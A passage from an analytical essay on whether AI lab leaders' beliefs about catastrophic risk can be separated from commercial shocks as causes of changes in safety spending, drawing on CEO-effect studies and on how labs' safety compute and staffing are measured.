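# Commercial shocks and leadership changes at AI labs: can the effect of leaders' beliefs on safety spending be isolated?

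## Why a leadership change and a market shock are hard to tell apart

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from AI, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It puts extra duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Few companies work at that scale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the largest as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

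Safety work at such a lab is the research, testing and engineering that aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Staff might test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, study a model's internal workings, or train it to behave as its developers intend. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) sorted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered what incentive a company has to pursue each line of research. They found few or no papers in three lines, and did not expect the incentive for these to grow much: multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting with one another), safety by design (building systems whose good behavior can be proved, for example), and "model organisms" of misalignment (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave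 to study how it happens). A model that follows instructions reliably is a better product, so a lab would pay for some of the work on reliability under almost any management, but safety work that no customer will pay for depends on someone in charge thinking it is worth the money.

The harm that safety spending is meant to prevent is catastrophic and has not happened yet, and most of the benefit of preventing it would go to people outside the company. How much to spend therefore depends heavily on how likely a lab's leaders think the harm is, which is the main reason to expect their beliefs to matter. The founding of Anthropic is the example people cite most often. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, left OpenAI with a group of colleagues and has attributed the split to concerns over AI safety, according to a profile by the investor research firm Contrary Research. The same profile also quotes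 a press report that traces the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after it took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Both accounts can be true, so the split may reflect both the leaders' beliefs and the large commercial event that came just before it.

### One fall, two causes

Call the share of a lab's compute, staff or money that goes to safety work its *safety allocation*. A *leadership change* is a change in who decides the lab's budget and priorities, whether or not the chief executive's name changes. A *commercial shock* is an abrupt change in the lab's revenue, competition, hiring costs or need for capital. For a single leadership change, the simplest way to write down what happened is:

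change in safety allocation = b × (change in leaders' beliefs) + c × (change in commercial pressure) + other causes

Here b is the number of percentage points the allocation moves when leaders become one unit more worried about catastrophic risk, on whatever scale is used to measure worry, and c is the number it moves when commercial pressure rises by one unit. b is probably positive and c negative, though c could be positive for safety work that customers want. "Other causes" covers everything else, such as a new law that requires more testing.

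Suppose the share of spending that goes to safety falls from 8 percent to 5 percent after new leaders arrive during a price war, and nothing else changes. If the price war would have lowered the share to 6 percent under the old leaders, the change in leaders' beliefs lowered it by another point. If the price war would have lowered it to 4 percent, the change in beliefs raised it by a point. An outsider sees the same fall in both cases. That fall is the sum of two unknown effects, so a single observation can't establish the size of either one, or even whether the new leaders raised or lowered the share.

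The price war can also lower the share of staff who work on safety without anyone deciding to cut safety work. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, 80 of them on safety. If it hires 600 people to build products and keeps the safety team the same size, the safety share falls from 8 percent to 5 percent.

More observations help only if beliefs and pressure move separately. If pressure at every lab rises by k units each time leaders become less worried by one unit, the change in allocation is always (b − kc) times the change in beliefs. An analyst can then estimate b − kc but not b alone, however many leadership changes there are. To isolate b, the analyst needs a lab where only the leaders or only the market changed.

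The equation also adds the two effects together, which may well be wrong, because a worried leader might protect the safety team most when money is short. Suppose the old and new leaders would both spend 8 percent on safety in calm conditions, but in a price war the old leaders would spend 7 percent and the new ones 5. Beliefs account for 2 of the 3 lost points if the leaders are compared in the price war, and for none if they are compared in calm conditions. Both answers are correct, so the share of the fall due to beliefs depends on the conditions chosen for the comparison. For a lab that is in a price war, the comparison under those conditions is usually the useful one.

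### Four reasons why shocks and new leaders arrive together

How to treat a commercial shock depends on how it came to accompany the leadership change.

A market shock may cause both a leadership change and a cut in safety spending. Suppose revenue collapses, the board fires the chief executive, and the successor trims every team, including safety, as anyone in the job would have done. The shock is then a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the leadership change and safety spending and so can make the first appear to cause the second. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines confounding as a gap between what we observe among cases where something happened and what would follow if we made it happen. Labs with new leaders may spend less on safety on average even if installing new leaders would change nothing. This worry is realistic. *CEO turnover and relative performance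 evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2015) found, in a sample of 3,365 chief executive departures, that a fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of a forced exit. The standard remedy is to hold the shock constant by comparing labs that changed leaders with labs that didn't after the same shock, which is impossible with only one lab.

A leadership change and a market shock may also coincide by chance. For example, a founder might retire for health reasons in the same month that a rival releases a much cheaper model. Over many leadership changes, such coincidences would tend to cancel out, because some would come with good commercial news and some with bad, whereas a confounder biases the estimate in the same direction each time. In a single case, however, the rival's model accounts for some unknown part of the fall in safety spending, and the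 analyst has to estimate how much.

A leadership change can also cause the shock. A board removes a chief executive, investors lose confidence, researchers leave for competitors, and the lab cuts its safety budget because it is short of money. The funding crisis is a *mediator*, a step through which the leadership change has its effect. Subtracting it as "commercial pressure" would remove part of the effect being measured. If 2 of the 3 lost points came through a crisis that the leadership change created, the change caused the loss of all 3, but an analyst who controls for the crisis will report only 1. For this reason, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), another textbook, generally advises against controlling for variables determined after the event under study.

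The rule is a bit too simple for AI labs, because part of a crisis may have been coming anyway. In *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026) show how to handle a variable that responds to the event under study but would also have affected the outcome without it. (Difference-in-differences compares changes over time between units that an event hit and units that it did not.) In their example, workers who lose their jobs tend to move into lower-scoring occupations, so controlling for current occupation hides some of the effect of job loss. But occupation also affects how earnings would have grown without the job loss, so ignoring it makes for a poor comparison. The study therefore controls for the occupation each worker *would have had* without losing the job, which nobody observes and which has to be estimated first. The resulting estimates of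 the effect on earnings were roughly 30 percent smaller than those from the two usual practices, controlling for current occupation and leaving occupation out.

For a lab, the missing quantity is the funding pressure it would have faced under its old leaders. If half of the 2-point squeeze was coming anyway, the leadership change lowered safety spending by 2 points. The figure would be 3 points if none of the squeeze was coming anyway, and 1 point if all of it was. Caetano and colleagues acknowledge that in some applications no believable assumption recovers the missing quantity, so the effect stays unknown. Researchers with data on thousands of workers can at least model occupations statistically, but with one lab they have to rely on judgment to estimate what investors would otherwise have done.

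The shock may also determine which beliefs the next leader is chosen for. A lab that suddenly needs tens of billions of dollars will look for someone investors trust, and that person may worry less about catastrophe than the predecessor did. Something similar happens in ordinary companies. *When do nice guys finish last?* (2026), a study in the *Strategic Management Journal*, used rising import competition from China to show that pressure for layoffs drives out chief executives who care more about their employees, with some dismissed and others choosing to leave. Darvishan (2020), in the doctoral dissertation *CEO-Firm Matches*, found that firms exposed to more competition by tariff cuts were more likely to keep or appoint chief executives with skills suited to fierce competition and short-term results.

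Even when a shock selects the leader, the leader's beliefs can affect safety spending. The new chief executive may cut safety work out of sincere doubt that it is needed. If a more worried candidate would have kept it under the same pressure, b is large. But the board would never have picked this person without the shock, so the shock also caused the cut, through the new leader's beliefs. Selection of this kind makes beliefs and pressure move together from one case to the next, which makes b and c impossible to separate. It can also favor worried candidates. After a public safety failure, for example, a board might look for someone known for worrying about safety.

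More than one of these links can hold at once. A shortage of capital may force out one leader, influence the choice of the next, and get worse because of the disruption that follows.

### Beliefs come in a bundle

Even if a study could separate the leadership change from the market shock, it would measure the effect of replacing one set of leaders with another, and leaders differ in much more than their beliefs. A new chief executive also brings different skills, such as raising money or shipping products, and different loyalties, which affect who gets promoted and which projects survive. Reporting lines often change at the same time. A safety team that used to report to the chief scientist may now report to the head of product, and may lose compute in the next budget even though nobody's beliefs about extinction risk have changed.

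Political scientists face the same problem when they study how politicians' traits affect outcomes. More than a hundred published articles compare districts that narrowly elected one type of politician, such as a woman or a member of the governing party, with districts that narrowly elected another. Marshall (2024), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, argues that these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the trait. University graduates, for example, also differ from other politicians in their policy preferences. Looking only at close races adds a second problem. If voters prefer graduates, then a graduate who barely won must have had something that put voters off, such as an unpopular policy. Marshall calls these offsetting traits "compensating differentials", and they would appear even if university education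 were assigned at random.

The same selection logic applies to AI labs, though the parallel is loose because boards do not hold close elections. If investors regard worry about catastrophe as a handicap, a worried candidate who still gets the job probably has a compensating strength, perhaps an unusual talent for raising money. Any difference in safety allocation between that leader's lab and one under an unworried chief executive then reflects both the worry and the talent. The extra money might fund more safety research, or it might fund product teams that shrink safety's share, so even the direction of the error is hard to guess.

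Marshall's alternative is to estimate the combined effect of a leader's beliefs and other traits. This is the right quantity for a board choosing between two actual candidates, because it can't appoint a candidate's beliefs without the rest of the person. It is much less useful for finding out whether beliefs about AI risk themselves protect safety work.

### What leaders believed beforehand

To measure the change in beliefs, one has to know what the outgoing and incoming leaders thought, and the evidence should predate the leadership change. Later statements are suspect because a chief executive who has just cut a safety team has a strong incentive to say the risk now looks smaller, and may be saying so because of the cut.

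The most convenient early record of lab leaders' views is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety on May 30, 2023. It states that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The release noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

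A signature is decent evidence that someone was willing to treat extinction as a serious possibility in public before most of the leadership changes of the following years. The date is firm only for people named in the original release of May 2023, because the list stayed open to new names and doesn't show when each was added. A signature is weak evidence of much else. Signing took little effort, and the statement doesn't commit anyone to a budget. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50 percent, and those two people might run a lab very differently. People also change their minds, so a signature from 2023 is an unreliable guide to what a leader thought in 2026.

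A missing signature is even harder to interpret. The trade publication Mobile World Live saw Meta's absence as consistent with the company's recent message that fears about AI may be overblown. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* suggested instead that the organizers' networks may not have reached Meta, or that company policy may have kept employees from signing. Another commenter replied by asking how much influence Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent skeptic of extinction risk, really had over the company's policy. The same question applies to any lab, because the beliefs that matter for safety allocation are those of whoever controls the budget, who may not be the person with the best-known opinions.

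The biggest drawback of using signatures to measure beliefs is that so many lab leaders signed. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, there were signatories on both sides of the dispute. Altman had signed, and so had Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who sat on the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had signed too. Since signatures give all these people the same score, the belief term in the equation is zero, however large b may be. Any later fall in safety work would then be attributed to commerce or other causes, even if beliefs had caused it. Telling such leaders apart takes finer evidence, such as what they had written about how fast to build and what they were prepared to give up for safety.

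## What studies of chief executives found about separating leaders from circumstances

Economists and management researchers have tried for more than fifty years to measure how much of what happens at a company is due to its chief executive. Boards don't appoint or dismiss chief executives at random, so these researchers faced the same problem as someone studying an AI lab, but they had records of hundreds or thousands of companies. Most looked at profits and investment, and a few looked at activities that, like safety work, mainly benefit people outside the company.

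### Dividing up the variation

This line of research starts with Lieberson and O'Connor (1972), who asked how much of the variation in large companies' results was due to their leaders. They attributed as much of the variation as possible to the state of the economy in each year, then to the industry, then to lasting features of the company, and only the remainder to leaders. This order tends to understate leaders' influence. If a founder builds a company that does well for decades, much of the founder's contribution is counted as a feature of the company.

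This left little for leaders to explain, and the study became the main evidence for the view that circumstances constrain leaders too tightly for them to matter much. Thomas (1988) reexamined it and argued that this study and its successors had consistently shown individual leaders making a difference. Both readings are possible because a small share of the variation in a large company's profits can still be a lot of money. *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) reports that later estimates of the chief executive's share are most often near 15 percent. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found that the share had grown considerably in the United States over the decades.

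A share of 15 percent sounds substantial until one asks what luck alone would produce. Suppose a company's yearly profits are pure luck, and four equally able chief executives run it for five years each. Their average profits will still differ, because five years is too short for luck to even out. Giving each of the four a separate average will explain 3/19 of the variation in the company's profits in a typical case, or about 16 percent, although none of them made any difference. (With k leaders and n years, the expected share is (k − 1)/(n − 1).)

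Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, used data on the 1,500 largest US companies from 1993 to 2012 and concluded that most of the performance that studies credit to chief executives could be chance, as the trade publication Carrier Management (2015) reported. Quigley and Graffin replied that Fitza's method substantially overstates the role of chance, and that a different statistical model shows a chief executive effect well above chance. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that this more advanced model doesn't remove the problem under realistic assumptions about how chance affects a company.

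In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) proposed testing for leader effects by repeatedly assigning leaders to periods at random and checking whether the real assignment explains more of the variation in outcomes than the random ones do. They found significant effects for political leaders, particularly outside democracies, but little evidence that chief executives influence their companies' performance.

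That weakens the case that leaders have large effects on profits. It is less discouraging for a study of safety spending, because leaders set budgets fairly directly, whereas profit also depends on customers, competitors and the economy. The bigger problem is that shuffling the dates of leadership changes only accounts for chance. If boards tend to replace leaders just when a company's results start to rise or fall, the real dates will match those turning points better than the shuffled dates do, even if the leaders have no effect.

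### Following managers from one company to another

A different approach is to watch the same person in two places. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, assembled records of about 600 large US companies between 1969 and 1999, and of slightly more than 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more companies. Only 117 of these managers went from one chief executive's job to another. The rest included finance chiefs and heads of divisions. For each policy, such as borrowing or research spending, they estimated an equation of this form:

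policy = year effect + company effect + measured conditions + manager effect + unexplained remainder

The company effect is whatever is permanently different about a company, and the measured conditions include its size and cash flow. The manager effect is what the same person's companies have in common after accounting for both. Researchers have to exclude managers who have worked at only one company, because the data don't show which habits are the manager's and which are the company's. This would exclude most founders.

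Adding the manager effects to the equation raised the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average. For research and development, the result most relevant to AI labs, the share rose from 78 to 79 percent when chief executives were added, and to 83 percent when finance chiefs and other senior managers were added too. So the people with the most influence on a research budget may rank below the chief executive.

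Managers also seemed to take their habits with them. If a manager's first company spent one percentage point more on research than its circumstances predicted, the second company spent about 0.65 points more. Bertrand and Schoar used a placebo test to check whether the second company had already been heading that way. They repeated the calculation for the three years before the manager arrived, when the manager can't have had any effect, and the figure fell to 0.09.

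The test rules out the possibility that the company was already changing, but not that the board decided on a change and waited for the right person to carry it out. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged this and said they were not trying to estimate a causal effect, since top executives are never assigned to companies at random. They had some evidence against the idea that boards simply match managers to conditions. If matching fully explained the manager effects, removing the measured conditions from the regression should have made those effects look bigger, but it hardly changed them. However, the regression never included the conditions that matter most to a board, such as what it has privately concluded about the company's strategy.

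### Deaths in office

Jenter and Kanaan showed that industry downturns made forced exits more likely between 1993 and 2009. Boards made some allowance for events outside the chief executive's control, but too little. A weak stock market also raised the risk of dismissal, though by less. An earlier version of the paper noted that this was surprising, because studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found that boards filtered out such events. The industry result depends a good deal on how researchers model dismissals, whereas the link between a company's own poor results and dismissal holds under almost any model. Trade policy is a cleaner source of commercial shocks, since a single company has little control over it. *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* links large tariff cuts, which expose an industry to foreign competition, to more forced departures.

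Researchers studied leaders' deaths to find departures whose timing was unrelated to recent results. When a leader dies of a heart attack or in a plane crash, any unusual change afterwards is easier to attribute to the change of leader.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, applied the idea to countries. They collected records of 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations because conditions in a country may provoke one. Of the remaining deaths, which were from illness or accident, 57 had usable growth data from before and after. For each of these, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the average in the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

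Growth neither rose nor fell on average after these deaths (the mean change was −0.1 percentage points), which is what one would expect if a successor is as likely to be better as worse. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed by *more than usual*, in either direction. Their statistic, J, is the average squared change in growth around a death, divided by the squared change that a country's ordinary fluctuations would produce. It should be close to 1 if leaders make no difference, and it came out at 1.31. If successive leaders are no more alike than two leaders picked at random, the excess over 1 also gives the size of the effect:

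θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / T

Here θ is the extra yearly growth under a leader one standard deviation better than average, σ is the typical size of a yearly fluctuation (6 percentage points), and T is the number of years averaged on each side (5). θ is then about 1.5 percentage points a year, a very large effect for one person to have on an economy.

To check the design, Jones and Olken shifted the dates of the deaths back by five or six years and found nothing unusual. They also found that growth did not predict which leaders would die. They noted that the test would miss a real effect if successors resembled their predecessors or if the outcome already fluctuated a lot. Both conditions are plausible at AI labs, where new leaders often come from inside and budgets swing widely from year to year.

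The effect came from autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 points, and was strongest where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken could detect no effect in democracies, though their data included few deaths of democratic leaders. By analogy, a founder who controls most of the votes should matter more to a company's spending than a chief executive who answers to an active board. *Leader Value Added*, a later attempt to estimate each national leader's contribution separately, casts some doubt on the finding that leaders matter more in autocracies, because autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant effect.

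It also found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect, and that average growth during a leader's time in office was largely useless as a measure of that leader's contribution. Jones and Olken warn that any one match between a change of leader and a change in growth may be a coincidence. This applies even to China, where growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards, though there are good historical reasons to credit the difference to the change of leader. Their study of 57 leaders' deaths shows that leaders differ in their effect on growth, but not how large any one leader's effect was.

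### The same test on companies

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) applied the design to companies and found no effect like the one in autocracies. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. It studied chief executives who left because of death or poor health, and some of the analysis also included natural retirements. Growth in assets, investment, debt and profitability did not change abnormally after these departures. The published version also applied Jones and Olken's test for increased variability and found that company policies varied no more than usual.

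After non-accidental departures, such as dismissals, policies did change by an unusual amount, and the changes were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues took this as a sign that leaders do affect policy, but that boards anticipate the effect and choose leaders who will take the company in the direction they want. If that is right, when a lab dismisses its chief executive and then cuts safety spending, the board might have wanted the cut and chosen a successor whose beliefs would lead to it, so those beliefs would not be the underlying reason for the cut.

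Fee and colleagues also directly challenged Bertrand and Schoar. They found no evidence that managers carry a style from one employer to the next, and argued that the standard statistical test for manager effects is unsuited to that purpose.

*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023, revised May 2026), the largest recent study of deaths, partly reopens the question. It covers 449 chief executives of listed US companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. Share prices barely moved on average over the four days around a sudden death, but they fell by at least 13 percent in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11 percent in another tenth. The average return was −5.9 percent when a founder under 59 died and +7.0 percent when a founder over 65 died. Investors evidently thought that some leaders would be hard to replace and that companies would be better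 off without others.

The companies' later accounts showed a similar pattern. The average return on assets fell by only 0.1 percentage points after a sudden death, but the typical change, up or down, was 1.3 points larger than normal. Companies whose shares had dropped the most on the news went on to do worse, so investors' reactions seem to have been informed. Jenter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found no average effect because good and bad effects cancel out.

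Cancellation can't be the full explanation, because Fee and colleagues looked for unusual spread as well as an average change. Part of the disagreement may come from the mix of cases. Fee and colleagues pooled their 109 deaths, sudden and otherwise. Jenter and colleagues analyzed the two kinds separately and found no unusual spread in operating performance after deaths that followed an illness, so pooling may have diluted the effect. Deaths after an illness also make a weaker natural experiment. Half of the illnesses with a known start lasted more than about four and a half months, which leaves time to plan a handover. The longer a sick executive stays on, the more staying is a choice that may reflect how well the company is run.

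Even a chief executive's sudden death both changes the leader and disrupts the company. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) avoids the change of leader by studying chief executives who were hospitalized and then returned. It covers 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012, most of them small or medium-sized. Profitability and investment suffered while the chief executive was away, but the hospitalization of other senior executives had no similar effect. The damage was greater in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people, and AI labs fit both descriptions. In an early draft from 2010, companies also declined after the death of their chief executive or a member of the chief executive's family, but not after the death of a board member.

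The hospital design is arguably the cleanest of these, because the company keeps the same leader throughout. But it measures only what a company loses when its leader can't work, which is mostly effort and attention. A chief executive who spends a month in hospital has the same beliefs before and after, so the design can't show how a lab's safety budget would change under a leader with different beliefs.

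### Politics, daughters and social responsibility

Two studies come closer to testing the effect of leaders' beliefs. Both use ratings of *corporate social responsibility*, which score companies on areas such as the environment, human rights and treatment of employees. Work in these areas resembles safety work in that outsiders get much of the benefit, though customers may also reward companies for it. The ratings measure conduct and policies, so they are only a rough guide to spending.

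Di Giuli and Kostovetsky (2011), in *Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to Go Green?*, found that US companies score higher on social responsibility when their founders, chief executives and directors are Democrats than when they are Republicans. This is what we would expect if leaders' values affect what they spend money on. But companies based in Democratic-leaning states also scored higher, and they are more likely to find Democratic executives, staff and customers nearby. *Red, blue, and purple firms* measures the politics of the whole workforce at Fortune 500 companies by employees' political donations, and finds that these also predict advances in social responsibility. If employees push for such policies and also prefer a leader who shares their politics, the leader's views could predict the rating without affecting it. Similarly, an AI lab with many researchers who worry about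 safety might end up with both a chief executive who shares that worry and a large safety team.

An ideal test would use something that shifts a leader's values without affecting the company. Cronqvist and Yu (2017), in *Shaped by Their Daughters*, proposed the sex of the leader's children. They argue that women tend to care more than men about the well-being of others, and that a daughter can pass some of this concern on to her parents. Each child's sex is close to random, but the test must compare executives with the same number of children. Someone with four children has about a 94 percent chance of having at least one daughter, compared with about 50 percent for someone with one child, and people with large families may differ in other ways.

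In a sample of 416 chief executives of S&P 500 companies, those with a daughter ran companies whose ratings were about 9.1 percent higher than the median company's, according to a summary by the University of Miami (2017), where Cronqvist taught. The difference was 11.9 percent in an earlier version with 379 companies, according to Money magazine, but estimates often shrink as the data grow.

The finding about daughters is the best available evidence that a leader's personal outlook, and not just the market, affects how much a company does for outsiders. Although having a daughter is a matter of chance, boards choose chief executives, and a board that wants a more responsible company might favor people whose outlook a daughter has already changed. Having a daughter could also change more than one attitude, for example by making a parent more cautious about risk. No comparable evidence exists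 for beliefs about AI catastrophe. It would require a chance event that made some lab leaders more worried than others and had no other effect on their labs, and it is hard to think of one. Alarming results from a lab's own model, for instance, would worry its leaders but would also change its product plans and legal exposure.

### The departure that a study would need

Without an accident of that kind, the most useful event is a departure whose timing is unrelated to the company's prospects. Sudden deaths fit best. Illnesses fit less well, and retirements at the normal age fit only if the leader didn't change the date because of how business was going. Dismissals, resignations after a dispute, moves to a better offer and reorganizations that the board orders in response to a competitor don't qualify.

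Even when a chief executive dies at a random time, the successor isn't random, because the board picks someone to suit current conditions. This matters less across a hundred deaths, because some happen in good times and some in bad, so the successors' circumstances roughly average out. They can't average out with only one death. Even with perfectly random timing, a researcher could estimate only the effect of replacing the whole person, not the effect of beliefs alone.

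The number of cases therefore matters as much as their quality. Most older studies of share prices after executives' deaths covered 24 to 81 chief executives, and most found average effects close to zero. Jenter and colleagues needed 152 sudden deaths to show that this average combined large positive and negative effects. The 57 deaths that Jones and Olken used were barely enough. By their formula, a J of 1.31 or higher from 57 deaths would occur about 6 percent of the time if leaders made no difference.

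There are only about five frontier labs. Suppose each lost its leader to a sudden death, and the changes that followed were as large, relative to ordinary fluctuations, as those in the country data. Chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about a quarter of the time. To pass the usual 5 percent threshold, J would have to exceed 2.2, which means squared changes more than twice their normal size.

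## How safety allocation has been measured

With so few labs to study, researchers need to measure the outcome accurately. They need data on each lab's safety allocation before and after the leadership change, defined the same way both times, but frontier labs have published almost no such data. Outsiders might measure the number of safety staff, their pay, the compute they use or the research they publish. Any of these can rise or fall while the amount of safety work stays the same.

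### Staff and pay

Headcount is the most intuitive measure, but a lab and its critics can accurately describe the same change in staffing as growth or decline. Suppose a lab has 500 staff, 50 of them on safety, and two years later has 1,000 staff, 60 of them on safety. The number of safety staff has grown by 20 percent, while their share of all staff has fallen from 10 percent to 6 percent.

Which figure is more useful depends on how the need for safety work grows. Testing one model for dangerous abilities takes about as many people in a large company as in a small one, so 60 people are better than 50 for that job. If the larger company also trains more models, the 60 may have less time for each than the 50 did. Recent hires are probably a better basis for judging new leaders than either figure, because leaders inherit most of their staff. This lab put 10 of the 500 people it added, or 2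 percent, on safety.

Even the 2 percent can mislead. Suppose 300 of the original 500 staff were researchers, counting the safety team, and 450 of the 500 new people went into sales and customer support. The number of researchers then rose from 300 to 350, and safety's share of them rose from 16.7 to 17.1 percent. The lab hired mostly sales and support staff because it had many new customers, as it would have under almost any management, and safety kept pace with the rest of research. Safety's share of research staff is therefore usually a better measure than its share of all staff.

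Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of effort as AI does more of the research. Claude, Anthropic's model, led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. If a safety team of 60 people lost most of its AI agents, it could do much less work with no change in headcount.

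Safety's share of payroll gives more weight to senior people, who presumably get more done. But it can fall without anyone changing jobs when rivals bid up pay for people who train models, as they did in 2025.

### One week of compute at Anthropic

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on September 17, 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research from July 13 to 20. Its chief executive had called for a coordinated slowdown days before the release, and the company wanted other labs to adopt the same metrics. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An inspector can count chips and log their use but can't measure researchers'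 attention that way.

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it excludes the chips that serve customers. It is also a poor measure of total effort. IT之家 noted Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A team that studies the inner workings of a finished model might employ many researchers and use few chips, so a lab that spends 6 percent of its research compute on safety could have a much larger share of its researchers working on it.

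One week of data can't show a trend and may not be typical. Suppose safety uses 6 units of compute every week and other research uses 94, until the lab starts a training run that adds 100 units a week for two months. Safety's share drops to 3 percent during the run and returns to 6 percent afterward, although the amount of compute it uses never changes. The estimate could serve as a baseline if Anthropic repeats it with the same method. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, and expects the figures to shift if labs agree to slow down.

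Anthropic gave further detail in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. The company states that all its chips form "a single, fungible pool", which it divides between customers, internal needs, research and the building of new models, and that demand has usually been greater than supply. The economist Gan (2026) used the filing in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* to study who should give up compute if safety is to get more.

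With a single pool, customer demand and safety research compete for the same chips, and managers can move chips between them without waiting for next year's budget. The compute share should therefore respond equally quickly to new leaders and to commercial shocks, which makes it a sensitive measure but doesn't help separate the two causes. The pool may also be less flexible than the phrase implies, since the filing warns that leased or dedicated hardware might not suit the company's needs well.

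Gan calculated from Anthropic's financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 percent in 2025 and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went to research, model development, internal use and free users of Claude. Because the 38 and 27 percent figures are upper limits, paying customers' actual share may have fallen by less than 11 points, or not at all.

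These accounts show that safety's measured share depends heavily on the total used. Suppose that all compute not used to serve paying customers went to research, that the limits are the true figures, and that safety took 6 percent of research compute in both periods. Safety's share of all compute spending would then have risen from 3.7 to 4.4 percent. An analyst who saw only that share might attribute the rise to a change in the leaders' beliefs, even though safety's share of research compute had stayed the same.

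Total spending is growing so fast that the dollar amount spent on safety is a poor measure of a lab's priorities. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. When spending quadruples in a year, a lab can halve safety's share and still spend twice as much on it. Safety spending would therefore be expected to rise whether or not a lab's leaders were worried about risk.

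No other frontier lab appears to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give 20 percent of its compute to safety, but the promise doesn't show how much compute safety work received. The closest numbers are estimates, cited by Gan, that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. These estimates include safety but don't separate it from other research. In November 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) still proposed regular, audited reports of compute use as a first step. Until several labs publish such reports, researchers can't use this measure to compare a lab that changed leaders with one that didn't.

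### What counts as safety work

To calculate the share of compute used for safety, someone must first decide which jobs are safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a lab could classify its jobs. The lab would log details of every job, such as who ran it, on which chips and with what code and data, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. An AI classifier and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, and an outside auditor would check the result.

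Their made-up example of a disclosure assigns 64 percent of compute to capabilities research, 4 percent to other research, 4 percent to classifiers that detect misuse, and 21 percent to serving customers, and leaves 7 percent idle. If the "other research" is all safety work, the lab could report its safety share as 4 percent of all compute, 6 percent of research compute (4 parts in 68), or, counting the misuse classifiers, 8 percent of all compute.

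Work that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as training it to follow instructions reliably, is the hardest to classify. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward counting work as capabilities, because they want a rule that labs can't evade by redescribing what they do. They acknowledge that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify everything perfectly.

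That rule is sensible for policing a slowdown, but a looser one can lead to a different conclusion about leaders. If a new chief executive moves 20 researchers from studying how models might deceive their developers to making the company's chatbot more reliable, safety work shrinks under the strict rule. If the lab counts all reliability work as safety, the amount of safety work hasn't changed. The strict rule seems better for this question, since customers would pay for reliability anyway.

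A wrong definition distorts a comparison over time less than it distorts a single figure. If a lab always counts an extra 2 percentage points of reliability work as safety, every reading is 2 points too high, but the change between readings is still correct. The comparison fails if the definition changes or the miscounted work grows or shrinks.

### Counting publications

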